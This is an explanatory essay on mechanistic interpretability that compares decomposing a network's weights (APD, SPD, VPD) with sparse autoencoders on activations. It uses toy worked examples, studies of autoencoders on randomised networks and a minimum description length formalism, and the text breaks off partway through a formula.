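# Why parameters rather than activations may be the right object for finding mechanisms in neural networks

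## Weights, activations and the search for mechanisms

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain how a trained neural network produces its outputs. A procedure called gradient descent trains the network by adjusting millions or billions of numbers, a little at a time, until the outputs are good. This produces a working network, but nobody has written down how it works. Researchers try to recover the learned algorithm by splitting the network into mechanisms, which are parts of the algorithm that each do one job and are used on only some inputs. For example, a language model might close brackets with one mechanism and store the fact that the sky is blue in another.

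Most researchers look for these parts in activations, the numbers a network computes while processing an input. Since 2025 a smaller group, first at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research and then at the interpretability company Goodfire, has argued for looking in the weights, the numbers the network learns during training.

### A network small enough to run by hand

Take a network that receives two numbers, x₁ and x₂. Its first layer multiplies them by the matrix

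$$W=\begin{pmatrix}3&1\\1&3\end{pmatrix}$$

which gives 3x₁ + x₂ and x₁ + 3x₂. Each result then goes through a ReLU, a function that leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. That gives the values of two hidden neurons. The second layer doubles the first neuron's value, adds the second neuron's value, and outputs the total.

On the input (1, 1) the first layer gives 4 and 4, the ReLU changes nothing, and the output is 2 × 4 + 4 = 12. On the input (1, −1) the first layer gives 2 and −2, the ReLU turns the −2 into 0, and the output is 4.

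The six weights, also called parameters, were the same in both runs: 3, 1, 1 and 3 in the first layer, and 2 and 1 in the second. The hidden values, which are called activations, were (4, 4) in one run and (2, 0) in the other. The weights listed in order form a parameter vector, (3, 1, 1, 3, 2, 1), which is a single point in a six-dimensional parameter space. The hidden activations are points in a space of only two dimensions.

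Real networks have the same imbalance on a larger scale. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, decomposed a small language model with 67 million parameters, whose main activation vector has 768 numbers at each word or word fragment. This difference in size is one good reason most people started with activations.

### Features first, circuits second

Early interpretability research studied single neurons, the natural part to examine, mostly in image classifiers. In *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic* (2025), Lee Sharkey, a co-founder of Apollo Research, writes that this first wave of the field ran from about 2012 to 2021 and ended with the problem of polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated things. If one neuron fires for both cat faces and car bonnets, there is no simple description of what it does.

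The leading explanation is superposition. A space of 768 dimensions has room for only 768 directions at right angles to one another, but it has room for many more that are nearly at right angles. If a network gives each feature (a property of the input, such as "this text is in German") its own direction, and only a few features are present at a time, it can represent more features than it has dimensions. The features then interfere with one another, because one that is present also registers faintly along the directions of others. Each neuron takes part in representing many features, which would explain why a single neuron can respond to both cats and cars. According to Sharkey, *Toy Models of Superposition*, a 2022 paper by Elhage and colleagues, studied the effect closely enough to start the search for a remedy.

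The remedy was the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network trained on the activations of the first. It learns to reconstruct each activation vector as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. The dictionary entries are called latents rather than features because a given latent may not match anything the original network treats as a feature. Bushnaq and colleagues mention a dictionary with 16 million latents for a single layer of GPT-4. A transcoder is similar, but it predicts a layer's output from that layer's input, so it can stand in for the layer. In a cross-layer transcoder, each latent writes to several later layers.

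In the second half of the activations-first programme, researchers connect the latents. For a given input, they estimate how strongly each active latent influenced later ones and draw the result as an attribution graph. They then search the graph for circuits, which are groups of connected latents that together carry out some task. The programme has taught the field a lot about what networks represent between input and output, as its critics readily acknowledge.

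*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) reviews the difficulties with sparse autoencoders (SAEs). Some look like engineering problems, such as rebuilt activations that never quite match the originals and dictionaries of different sizes that yield different latents. *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, a January 2025 essay from Apollo Research, raises a more basic worry. An SAE has access only to activations, which are transformed input data and so carry regularities of the data that the network may never use. The essay distinguishes features of the activations, which help to describe those vectors compactly, from features of the model, which the network's own computations depend on. A method that treats one layer's activations in isolation cannot tell the two apart.

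Transcoders partly avoid this problem because they have to account for what a layer does, and the essay calls them a step in the right direction. Bushnaq and colleagues raise a different objection. A transcoder is a substitute for the layer with its own, much wider architecture, and it can match the layer's outputs through steps the layer does not take. An explanation of the transcoder is then hard to trace back to the weights and nonlinearities that produced the layer's outputs.

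### The claim about the weights

*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq et al., 2025) starts from the idea that "gradient descent iteratively etches a neural network's mechanisms into its parameter vector". If training puts the mechanisms in the parameters, that is a natural place to look for them, while activations are what the mechanisms produce. The Apollo essay argues more bluntly that the weights contain the model's whole functional structure "because they are the model".

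In the toy network, replacing W with a matrix with rows (4, 0) and (0, 4) changes the arithmetic, but the input (1, 1) still produces the activations (4, 4), so these activations do not reveal which computation produced them. Someone who works with activations can fairly answer that a second input would distinguish the two matrices, since on (1, −1) the new one gives (4, 0) and the old one gave (2, 0). That answer is good enough for a network with six weights. A large part of the dispute is whether it still holds for a language model, where no sample of inputs comes near to covering the possibilities.

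Braun and colleagues set four requirements for any space that is supposed to contain mechanisms. One is that it should cover the whole range from doing everything the network does to doing nothing. Parameter space meets this requirement because the full parameter vector sits at one end, the all-zero vector at the other, and candidate mechanisms lie in between. A candidate counts as in between if it is shorter than the full vector and points at least partly the same way, so that its cosine similarity with the full vector (1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle) is positive.

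The space must also allow mechanisms that cross the network's architectural divisions. A vector in parameter space has an entry for every weight, so one mechanism can use a little of many neurons, parts of two attention heads (the units that move information between positions in a text), or weights in several layers. The space must also have room for superposition, in which a network has more functions than neurons. Finally, it must allow mechanisms that act on several dimensions together. Sharkey gives the example of a rotation in the AXRP interview *Lee Sharkey on Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition*. A layer that rotates its input needs all of its dimensions on every input, and splitting the rotation into separately useful features gains nothing.

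Parameter space meets all four criteria, but rather easily, because it contains every network of the given shape and so must contain the mechanisms if there are any. The hard part is picking them out, because infinitely many sets of vectors add up to the same parameter vector.

### Splitting a matrix

A parameter component is a vector in parameter space proposed as one mechanism, and all the components together must add up to the network's weights. In current methods the building blocks are smaller. A subcomponent is a piece of a single weight matrix with rank one, which means that it reads one direction in its input and writes one direction in its output. The toy matrix splits into two such pieces:

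$$\begin{pmatrix}3&1\\1&3\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}2&2\\2&2\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\-1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The sum piece, on the left, reads x₁ + x₂ and adds twice that amount to each neuron. The difference piece, on the right, reads x₁ − x₂, adds it to the first neuron and subtracts it from the second. As vectors in parameter space, they are (2, 2, 2, 2, 0, 0) and (1, −1, −1, 1, 0, 0). Their lengths are 4 and 2, compared with 5 for the whole network, and their cosine similarities with the whole network are 0.8 and 0.4, so both lie "in between" in the required sense.

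To ablate a piece, we remove it or multiply it by a number between 0 and 1, then check whether the output changes. On (1, 1) the difference piece computes 1 − 1 = 0, so halving or removing it leaves the output at 12, whereas removing the sum piece reduces the output to 0. On (1, −1) the sum piece computes 0, so we can remove it without changing the output. The causal importance of a piece measures how much of it is needed on a given input, on a scale from 0 to 1. If the importance is 0, we can shrink the piece by any amount, or remove it, without changing the output. An importance of 1 means the piece must stay whole. On (1, 1) the difference piece has importance 0 and the sum piece has importance 1.

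A piece can also be idle because of what happens downstream. On the input (1, −1), the ReLU sets the second neuron's output to zero, so the second-layer weight attached to that neuron could take any value without changing the network's output.

Now try the input (2, 0). The output is 14. Without the difference piece it is 12, without the sum piece it is 4, so both pieces matter. But W also splits by columns:

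$$\begin{pmatrix}3&1\\1&3\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}3&0\\1&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\0&3\end{pmatrix}$$

Here one piece depends only on x₁ and the other only on x₂. On (2, 0) the x₁ piece is enough, while on (1, 1) the network needs both. The six weights alone don't determine which split is better, because that depends on the inputs the network receives. Splitting by columns is better if x₁ and x₂ rarely occur together, and splitting into sum and difference is better if they are always equal or opposite.

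A parameters-first method still runs data through the network and computes activations, but it decomposes the weights. In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) start from this dependence on activations. They treat weights and activations as complementary and learn both decompositions together, tying each piece of a weight matrix to an activation feature that it reads or writes. They also show that, under their formulation, a transcoder is a special case of parameter decomposition, so the two approaches are less distinct than their proponents' slogans suggest.

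Choosing among splits therefore requires conditions, and Bushnaq and colleagues use four: the components add up to the original weights, as few as possible matter on any one input, each is as simple as possible, and those that do not matter can be removed in any combination. The second and third conditions reflect a preference for the shortest adequate description of what the network does. The fourth specifies "any combination" because two components might push the output in opposite directions by equal amounts. Removing both would leave the output unchanged, so a test that only removed all the apparently idle components at once would wrongly treat them as unused. Removing either one alone would change the output, showing that both are in use.

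### From APD to VPD

The first method built on these ideas was attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), which Braun and colleagues published in January 2025. Each of its components was a complete parameter vector. For each input, APD used gradients to estimate how much each component had influenced the output, kept only the top few, and trained those to reproduce the output by themselves. In three toy models whose mechanisms the researchers already knew, APD recovered the mechanisms with a small error. But it was impractical, because every component took up as much memory as the entire network and the method worked only within a narrow range of settings. One of those settings was the number of components to keep, which nobody would know in advance for a real model.

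Five months later, *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (SPD; Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) replaced the full-length vectors with rank-one subcomponents. SPD trains small auxiliary networks to predict each subcomponent's causal importance, instead of estimating it from gradients. During training, it scales every subcomponent by a random factor between its predicted importance and 1, and adjusts the subcomponents and auxiliary networks together so that the scaled network's output matches the original's. A penalty pushes the predicted importances towards zero, so a subcomponent keeps a high value only if the network needs it. Because the factors are random, any combination of ablations could be tested. Each subcomponent belongs to a single matrix, so subcomponents have to be grouped afterwards to recover a mechanism that spans several layers. SPD successfully decomposed all of APD's toy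 models and some harder ones, but the paper did not decompose a language model trained on ordinary text.

Goodfire released VPD, for adversarial parameter decomposition, in April 2026. Random ablations rarely find the most damaging combination, so VPD adds an optimiser that searches for it among the ablations allowed by the predicted importances. Training then reduces the damage those ablations cause. VPD also penalises subcomponents that matter on many inputs, because a single rank-one subcomponent can sometimes do two unrelated jobs. Bushnaq and colleagues applied the method to their four-layer language model, splitting 24 weight matrices into 38,912 subcomponents. About 10,000 of these stayed in use after training, and on average 205 mattered at each position in a text.

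That decomposition meets the "any combination" condition only in part. An adversarial search can find sets of supposedly idle subcomponents whose removal severely disrupts the model's predictions. The KL divergence, which is zero when two models make identical predictions and grows as their predictions diverge, was 0.83 after 20 steps of search and 40.2 after 320. The VPD paper treats greater robustness as desirable but argues that perfect robustness would be the wrong target, since an adversary can also exploit random noise in circuitry that is idle for all practical purposes. It leaves open how much robustness is enough.

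How well VPD scales to larger models is also unresolved. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (2026) reduces the computation needed by recovering only the mechanisms that process a chosen subset of the data. Cao and colleagues worked with larger models, one matrix at a time, and found that VPD did badly. On a matrix from the two-billion-parameter Gemma-2-2B, they showed a language model four text examples on which a component was active and one from a different component, and asked it to find the odd one out. It succeeded 62% of the time for their own method's components and 20% of the time for VPD's, the rate expected from guessing. They were comparing VPD with their own method and may not have tuned VPD optimally, but their discouraging result is still the most direct evidence so far of how VPD performs beyond small models.

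### What the view promises and what it assumes

Sharkey concludes from this that mechanisms are the fundamental units of a neural network and features are secondary. On this view, a feature is whatever property of the input activates a particular mechanism. This is supposed to solve three problems with the activations-first programme. Feature splitting, in which a larger dictionary replaces one broad latent with many narrow ones, should stop because components that must add up to fixed weights cannot grow freely in number. Computation spread over several layers or attention heads should need no special treatment because a parameter vector already spans them all. The gap between features and circuits should close because a component already describes how one set of activations becomes another. In mid-2025 Sharkey stressed that these were solutions "in theory".

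Much of the disagreement between people who work with activations and their critics is about what to study first. In the discussion under *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, one reader argued that activations are a very good place to start because a layer's activations form a fairly simple space containing everything the model needs for its prediction. Another agreed that understanding the weights is the final goal, but asked whether activations are a useful stepping stone. A third noted that studying the weights of a classifier that separates A from B tells someone nothing about its safety unless they know what A and B are. The essay's defenders conceded that they had no conclusive argument, and claimed only that a good decomposition very likely has to use information about how the model computes.

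Decomposing a network makes sense only if it is modular, with distinct parts that do different things on different inputs. Bushnaq and colleagues state this as an assumption. They call components that meet all their conditions strong candidates for the network's "ground truth" mechanisms, but add in a footnote that one must first accept, philosophically, that such mechanisms exist outside toy models. In a toy model, somebody built the parts in. Sharkey told AXRP that he had not made up his mind whether a language model has true parts or only better and worse explanations, the best being the shortest and simplest that fits.

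## Four small examples in which activations mislead

The Apollo essay distinguishes features of the activations from features of the model. The features of a layer's activations are the elements of the dictionary that describes that layer's activation vectors in the fewest bits. The features of the model are the ones that give the simplest causal graph of the whole network, where each node is a feature and an edge means that one feature helps to compute another. A simple graph here has few edges and separate clusters for separate jobs. Activation vectors are enough to find the first kind, but finding the second also requires knowing what the later layers do with those vectors.

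Searching a network's parameters may turn up different mechanisms from searching its activations. The essay gives four small examples in which this happens. Each one specifies what the network does, so we can check whether the activations would lead anyone to the right answer.

### A curve the network ignores

The first network computes a function of two numbers, x and y. In the data, every point (x, y) lies on a complicated curve, but the trained network treats x and y as if any combination could occur.

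Suppose the curve is a circle and the network computes x + y. An SAE trained on the activations would probably assign its latents to arcs, with one for the top of the circle, one for the right-hand side and so on. Each latent would fire on a recognisable group of inputs. But the circle is a property of the data, and the network would use the same weights to compute x + y if the points formed a square or a shapeless cloud.

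Real text reflects countless such regularities, and a finite network can learn to use only some of them. The Apollo researchers conclude that fully explaining a network's activations could be harder than fully explaining the network.

Looking at two layers at once doesn't necessarily help. One reader of the essay imagined a layer that only rotates the plane. A transcoder that predicts the rotated points from the original ones could still use one latent per arc, because the layer maps each arc to a rotated arc. The Apollo researchers agreed that ordinary transcoders share this weakness and the one the coloured shapes below illustrate.

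### The right curve in the wrong pieces

In the second example, the network does use the curve, which now winds through a ten-dimensional activation space. An SAE with 500 latents can approximate the curve well by assigning each latent a short segment, so that only a few latents are active at a time. But the network represents the curve with 100 directions, and its later layers compute with those. The network's approximation is coarser than the SAE's along most of the curve and finer on a few stretches that matter for its task.

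Suppose the SAE's 500 latents divide the curve evenly, while the network devotes 60 of its 100 directions to one twentieth of the length. On that stretch the SAE has 25 latents for 60 directions, so it merges points that the network distinguishes. Elsewhere it has 475 latents for 40 directions, or about twelve each, so it separates points that the network treats alike. A larger dictionary would reduce the first error and worsen the second.

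The Apollo researchers found a family of latents like this in GPT-2 small, an early language model, where the curve encodes the position of each token (a word or word fragment) in the text. They recognised that curve, but someone decomposing a layer generally won't know that its activations lie on a curve without much extra work.

### Coloured shapes

The third network represents four kinds of object: blue squares, red squares, blue circles and red circles. Its later layers read colour and shape separately. If we put colour on the first axis and shape on the second, a blue square is at (1, 1), a red square at (−1, 1), a blue circle at (1, −1) and a red circle at (−1, −1).

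Two dictionaries describe these points perfectly, and both have four entries. The composed dictionary has one entry for each corner, such as "blue square". The factored dictionary has the entries "blue" (1, 0), "red" (−1, 0), "square" (0, 1) and "circle" (0, −1). A blue square activates one latent in the composed dictionary and two in the factored one, "blue" plus "square". SAE training rewards having few active latents, so it picks the composed dictionary. Changing the strength of that reward probably won't change this, because the composed dictionary is sparser and equally accurate.

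Whether the SAE has made a mistake depends on the next layer, and the activations are the same four points whatever that layer does. If it reads only the first coordinate, the network is using colour, and "blue square" mixes colour with shape, which the network doesn't use. But the next layer might contain a neuron that computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), where x₁ and x₂ are the two coordinates. That neuron outputs 1 for blue squares and 0 for everything else, so "blue square" would be the right feature.

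One reader objected that an analyst could notice, without looking at any later layer, that the four points come from two independent choices. That's true, but, as the Apollo researchers replied, structure can be present in the activations without the model using it. Someone could also train the SAE to prefer factored dictionaries, but they would then be supplying the answer themselves and would have to know beforehand that it was right.

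SAEs don't always prefer composed features, as Lucius Bushnaq, one of the Apollo researchers, explained in the comments. Suppose each text mentions k of nine foods and k of nine cities. A factored dictionary has 18 entries, 2k of which are active on a given text. A composed dictionary has 81 entries, one for each food–city pair, and k² of them are active because every food in the text pairs with every city in it.

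| Items active per factor (k) | Active latents, composed (k²) | Active latents, factored (2k) | Sparser dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | composed |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | tie |
| 3 | 9 | 6 | factored |

Both dictionaries still describe the activations exactly. Suppose each pair's direction is the sum of its food and city directions. Then with k = 3, the nine active pairs, each at one-third strength, add up to the same vector as three foods and three cities at full strength.

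So when k goes from 1 to 3, a well-tuned SAE switches from the composed dictionary to the factored one, regardless of how the network uses the result. A network with k = 3 might well use all 81 pairs because some later calculation needs them. In both cases, which dictionary is sparser depends on how often things occur together in the data.

### Ten neurons that square a number

The fourth example is about by-products of a computation. A layer with ten neurons receives a number x and has to output x². Each neuron can only compute a ReLU of a scaled and shifted x, so the layer has to build the curve from straight pieces. One way to do this is

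$$x^2\approx \mathrm{ReLU}(x)+2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-1)+2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-2)+\dots+2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-9)$$

which is exact at every whole number from 0 to 10 and close in between. For x = 3 the ten neurons have the values (3, 2, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0), and the output is 3 + 2 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 9.

The output weights (1, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2) form one direction in the ten-dimensional space of hidden activations, and only the component of the activations along that direction affects the output. Changes along the nine directions at right angles to it have no effect. For instance, adding 2 to the first neuron's activation and subtracting 1 from the second's leaves the output unchanged, because 2 × 1 − 1 × 2 = 0.

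The activations don't show that the output direction is special. The first neuron is active for every positive x and varies the most, while the tenth stays at zero until x passes 9, yet the tenth has twice the output weight of the first. Principal component analysis (PCA), a standard method for finding the directions along which data varies most, would favour the early neurons here. One reader ran a version of the example without the shifts and got two dominant directions from PCA, one for positive inputs and one for negative inputs. Both came from the weights leading into the neurons, but the important direction is in the weights leading out.

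The answer is easy to read off the output weights in a layer this small, so the essay also gives a larger version. A layer with 40,000 neurons computes 80,000 functions and writes the results into a vector with 10,000 dimensions. Each function needs ten neurons, so each neuron takes part in twenty functions on average. Each function occupies a ten-dimensional subspace of the hidden space, and these subspaces must overlap because the hidden space has only 40,000 dimensions. If each subspace has one direction that matters, there are 80,000 useful directions and 720,000 by-products.

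The by-products would still look meaningful. Suppose a latent follows the fourth neuron of the squaring circuit, which is active when x is greater than 3. A researcher who looked up the texts that activate this latent most strongly would find the network squaring numbers above three, and would label the latent "squaring a number above three". The label correctly describes when the latent fires, but the network doesn't use that category in its computation. If each neuron were shared among twenty functions, the latents would be harder to interpret, though many directions would still seem to more or less make sense. The problem would appear later, when the researcher tried to draw circuits and found many of these latents connected to the next layer in complicated ways.

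A reader pointed out that gradients solve the small version. The derivative of the output with respect to the ten hidden values is (1, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2) on every input, so PCA on the gradients finds the right direction. This is a good reply, although a gradient describes what happens after the layer. The method may also be hard to use at scale. One of the Apollo researchers tried training with a related sparsity objective and found it brittle and painful, but cautioned that the setup had other complications.

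### Autoencoders trained on random networks

These examples don't prove that real SAEs go wrong in the same ways. One check is to replace a network's learned weights with random ones, which destroys whatever algorithm it had, and see whether the SAE's results get worse. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) did this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

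They trained SAEs on five versions of each model. The first was the normal trained model. The second replaced the weights with random numbers that had the same mean and variance as each original weight matrix, but kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent each token at the input. The third randomised the embeddings too. The fourth was the model before its first training step. The fifth, a control, kept the trained weights but gave each token a fresh random vector every time it appeared, so that no token had a consistent meaning.

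Each SAE was trained on 100 million tokens of text and had 64 times as many latents as the layer had dimensions, with 32 active at a time. The researchers sampled 100 latents from each SAE and had a language model, Llama 3.1 70B, write an explanation of each one from texts that activated it. Llama then received examples with certain tokens marked and used the explanation to judge whether the latent was active on those tokens. An explanation scores high if Llama can do this reliably. Such automatic scores are common because nobody can read tens of thousands of latents by hand.

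For the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the control scored close to guessing. The SAEs also reconstructed the activations about as well in the randomised networks as in the trained one. Using ten times as much training text gave similar results on the two models where it was tried. So a high score does not show that the network learned anything, let alone that the latent is part of a learned algorithm.

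As with the circle, the sparse structure probably comes from the input. If an input vector is a sum of a few directions d₁, d₂, …, then multiplying it by any matrix W gives a sum of equally few directions Wd₁, Wd₂, …. A random matrix therefore preserves the sparse structure of its input, and language has a lot of it. Heap and colleagues also found signs in toy networks that random layers can make their inputs look sparser. They left open which effect matters more in language models.

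The latents from the trained and random networks did differ. Those from the randomised networks mostly fired on one token or a handful of tokens, in late layers as well as early ones. For instance, one latent in layer 12 of the 6.9-billion-parameter model before training fired on the word "trainers". In the trained model, latents in later layers fired on a wider range of tokens, and some of these were still easy to explain. Heap and colleagues say that SAEs may well capture more from trained networks than from random ones, and that the usual average scores don't show it.

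Heap and colleagues also cite earlier evidence on the other side. In a 2023 study by Bricken and colleagues, the same kind of score did separate a trained one-layer transformer from a random one. Heap and colleagues' own results for smaller models are partly consistent with this, since the randomised versions of the 70-million-parameter model scored relatively low and the gap narrowed as the models grew. They also cite work on chess, where SAEs found much more meaningful structure in trained networks than in random ones. They suggest that useful chess concepts may not be rare in the way that word meanings are, which would leave less ready-made structure in the input.

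Later work has mostly confirmed the result and suggested better tests. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) repeated the comparison on GPT-2 and again found high explanation scores on a random network. But SAEs trained on the random network from different random starting points did not learn the same latents. Checking whether latents recur across SAEs could therefore catch some cases that explanation scores miss.

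*The Signs Were Always There* (2026) gives a more encouraging result for work on activations, though it examined a model's raw dimensions rather than SAE features. Its procedure found no usable features in untrained versions of Qwen 3.5-4B and Gemma 3-4B. In an untrained Mistral 7B, 11 of 175 candidates passed the threshold, and an unsupervised search found one feature, which responded to an incoherent set of tokens including "widely", "itched" and "installed". A method that looks at activations can evidently tell trained networks from random ones, but this doesn't show that a trained network uses the features the method finds.

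*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tests SAEs on artificial activations made from 3,200 known directions in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 active at a time. Each SAE had the correct dictionary size and sparsity. When some directions were much more common than others, as in real data, all four kinds of SAE accounted for 71% of the variance in the activations. Yet three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true directions, nearly all of them the most common ones, and the best, TopK, recovered 43%. When all directions were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9%, so the outcome depends a lot on the data and the design of the SAE. When frequencies were uneven, the SAEs missed most of the features known to be in the activations, which is a separate problem from working out what a network might do with those features.

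Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs on real activations from Gemma-2-2B, requiring the latents to stay close to random starting directions. These SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for ordinary SAEs. On a test of causal editing, such as making the model place Paris in Japan without changing its other facts about Paris, they scored 0.73 and ordinary SAEs scored 0.72. The constraint was fairly loose, since each direction could turn by up to 37 degrees. When the directions could not move at all, the editing score fell to about 0.6. Training therefore contributes something, but less than people had assumed from the usual scores. Korznikov and colleagues describe their findings as a criticism of those scores, not a verdict on SAEs.

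*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a brain-imaging study that found apparent responses to social scenes in a dead fish. It recommends comparing every finding with the result of the same analysis on a randomised network, but calls this a low bar. The deeper problem is that several incompatible explanations can fit the same evidence equally well. This happens with the coloured shapes, where two dictionaries fit the four points perfectly and the points don't show which one the network uses.

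### What steering can test

People who work with activations can test a supposed feature by steering, which means pushing the activations along the feature's direction and checking how the model's output changes. If the output changes as expected, the model presumably uses that feature. One reader raised steering as an objection to the essay's first example. Steering could show that a pattern in the data makes no causal difference to the model, and a reliable test for this would help people improve their methods even if no method found the right features the first time.

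In the squaring network, pushing the hidden activations along (2, −1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0) leaves the output unchanged, so steering correctly rejects that direction. But raising the fourth neuron by 1 increases the output by 2, so that direction passes the test even though it is only part of the one the network uses. Almost any direction would pass, because only those perpendicular to the output weights have no effect. A sceptic in the discussion asked how steering could distinguish a true feature from a direction close to one.

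Another test removes a direction from the activations instead of adding to it. *A necessity check for linear safety probes* notes that steering shows only that adding enough of a direction can change behaviour. To learn whether the behaviour depends on the direction, we have to delete it and see whether the behaviour disappears. In the squaring network with x = 5, deleting the fourth neuron's value reduces the output from 25 to 21, while deleting everything along the output direction reduces it to 0, so the size of the effect is more informative than a pass or fail. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* warns that removal can also mislead, because in large networks a second pathway sometimes compensates for the missing one.

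*Finding features in transformers*, a set of preliminary experiments, measured how strongly language models respond to different directions in their activations. It took thirty pairs of prompts that differed in one respect, such as being in English or Mandarin, and subtracted the average activations of one group from those of the other. It then gradually turned the activations of new prompts towards the resulting "contrastive" direction at an early layer and measured the change near the end of the model. For comparison, it also turned them towards SAE latents active on the same prompt, and towards random directions made from the differences between unrelated texts.

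Small turns in the contrastive direction had a large effect. Turns in the SAE directions had to be much larger, and in most cases these directions behaved like the random ones. The pattern held for Gemma 2-9B, Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen 3-1.7B, and for two other contrasts on Gemma (male versus female and Python versus Haskell). It also held at a different layer and with different ways of measuring the response.

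This is evidence against SAE latents as the units of computation, but it's weaker than it looks. The language of a text affects almost every word that follows, so a direction for "Mandarin" should have a bigger effect than a latent for a narrow topic, even if the model uses both. The contrastive directions also come from activations, so if they are real features, we can find at least some of the model's features from activations, provided we already know which concept to look for.

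### Whether a composed feature is good enough

Another reader thought the essay's standard was too strict. If an SAE finds "red square" where the model uses "red" and "square", the researcher has still learned that the model represents colours and shapes. They can also add the effects of "red square" and "red circle" on later layers to get the effect of "red". In this reader's view, the model doesn't use human concepts anyway, and researchers have to translate what it does into terms people can follow, so several translations may be equally acceptable. The by-products of the squaring circuit would be a nuisance, but they would at least be active when the model was squaring something.

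Bushnaq answered that the same defence would work for raw neurons. Neuron values describe a layer's activations perfectly, which no SAE does, and every feature in the model is some combination of them. So neurons also contain the right features "broken down differently", and one could reassemble those features with enough information about later layers. Yet researchers gave up on single neurons because they were so hard to understand. Bushnaq considers reassembling the features from downstream computation "the whole job of a decomposition".

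The reader granted much of this but argued that, in practice, people can tell that a model represents redness from a latent for red squares and not from a list of neuron values. The reader thought that knowing all the concepts a model represents would be a huge advance, even without knowing exactly how the model organises them, but doubted that current SAEs provide this knowledge.

I find the practical point persuasive as far as it goes.

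## Defining a mechanism by description length: a toy model with five features

The four coloured shapes could be described perfectly in two ways, and nothing in the activations favoured either one. Decomposing weights raises the same problem on a larger scale, since infinitely many sets of vectors add up to the same network. Braun and colleagues choose among them using the minimum description length principle, under which the best description is the shortest one that accounts for the data.

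The principle adds two lengths, which *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks* (2025) writes as |H| + |D:H|. |H| is the number of bits needed to state a hypothesis, and |D:H| is the number needed to state the data to someone who already has the hypothesis. Suppose a bent coin lands heads 900 times in 1,000 throws. Listing the throws one by one takes 1,000 bits. Stating that the coin lands heads 90% of the time takes perhaps 10 bits, and a code designed for such a coin then needs about 469 bits for the throws, for a total of about 479. Putting the whole list of throws into the hypothesis saves nothing, because |H| then grows to 1,000 bits. The idea goes back to a 1978 paper by Jorma Rissanen, and Geoffrey Hinton and Drew van Camp applied it to the weights of neural networks in 1993. *Minimum Description Length Hopfield Networks* (2023) cites both.

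APD describes what a network does on each input. It uses three of VPD's four conditions, which Braun and colleagues call faithfulness (the components add up to the original weights), minimality (few of them matter on any one input) and simplicity (each involves little machinery). Faithfulness ties the description to this particular network rather than another with the same behaviour, and it doesn't come from counting bits.

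### Counting the bits

A report could state which of a network's C components affected its output on an input x, and how strongly. Braun and colleagues call the strength of one such effect an attribution. If each attribution takes α bits to state, a report on every component takes Cα bits. If only a few components had any effect, it is shorter to list just those, each with its attribution and an index number, which takes log₂ C bits. With 1,024 components, 16-bit attributions and five components that had an effect, the full report takes 16,384 bits and the short one takes 5 × (16 + 10) = 130.

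Some mechanisms need more than one rank-one piece. Two pieces that always work together can share an index, so listing them as one component takes 10 + 2 × 16 = 42 bits instead of 52. This leads to an idealised loss for each input:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MDL}}(x)=\sum_{c=1}^{C}\lVert A_c(x)\rVert_0\Big(\alpha\sum_{l}\operatorname{rank}(P_{c,l})+\log_2 C\Big)$$

P_{c,l} is the part of component c that lies in weight matrix l, and its rank is the number of rank-one pieces needed to build it. A_c(x) is the attribution of component c on input x. ‖A_c(x)‖₀ is 1 if the attribution is nonzero and 0 otherwise, so only components in use add to the total.

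In the VPD paper, Bushnaq and colleagues use nearly the same formula to group subcomponents into components, and they work out when merging makes the description shorter. For two rank-one pieces that matter equally often, merging helps if

$$\alpha<\frac{r}{1-r}\cdot\frac{\log_2 C}{2}$$

where r is the fraction of the inputs needing one piece that also need the other. With 1,024 components and α = 16, the threshold is about 76%. Two pieces that occur together 80% of the time then count as one mechanism. If α is 32, the threshold rises to 86% and the same two pieces count as two mechanisms. At α = 0 everything merges and the decomposition is just the original network. So the network does not settle by itself how many mechanisms it has, because somebody has to choose α.

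Bushnaq and colleagues justify the two terms by imagining two recipients. One receives descriptions for an entire dataset, so the sender can transmit the dictionary of components once and then only the index of each component in use. The other receives the description of a single input and needs the matrices themselves, whose description length grows with their rank. α sets how much the second recipient matters. The justification assumes that people find shorter descriptions of single inputs easier to understand, and that reusing the same components across inputs makes the explanations easier to combine.

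### Three losses that gradient descent can use

Gradient descent needs quantities that change smoothly, but rank and the number of active components jump from one whole number to the next. APD therefore trains its components on substitutes. The loss for faithfulness is simple:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{faithfulness}}=\sum_{l,i,j}\Big(\theta^*_{l,i,j}-\sum_{c=1}^{C}P_{c,l,i,j}\Big)^2$$

Here θ* is the original parameter vector, and l, i and j index a weight's matrix, row and column. The loss is zero if the components add up exactly to the original weights.

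For minimality, APD starts from its gradient-based estimate of how much each component matters:

$$A_c(x)=\sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{o=1}^{d}\big(\nabla f_o\cdot P_c\big)^2}$$

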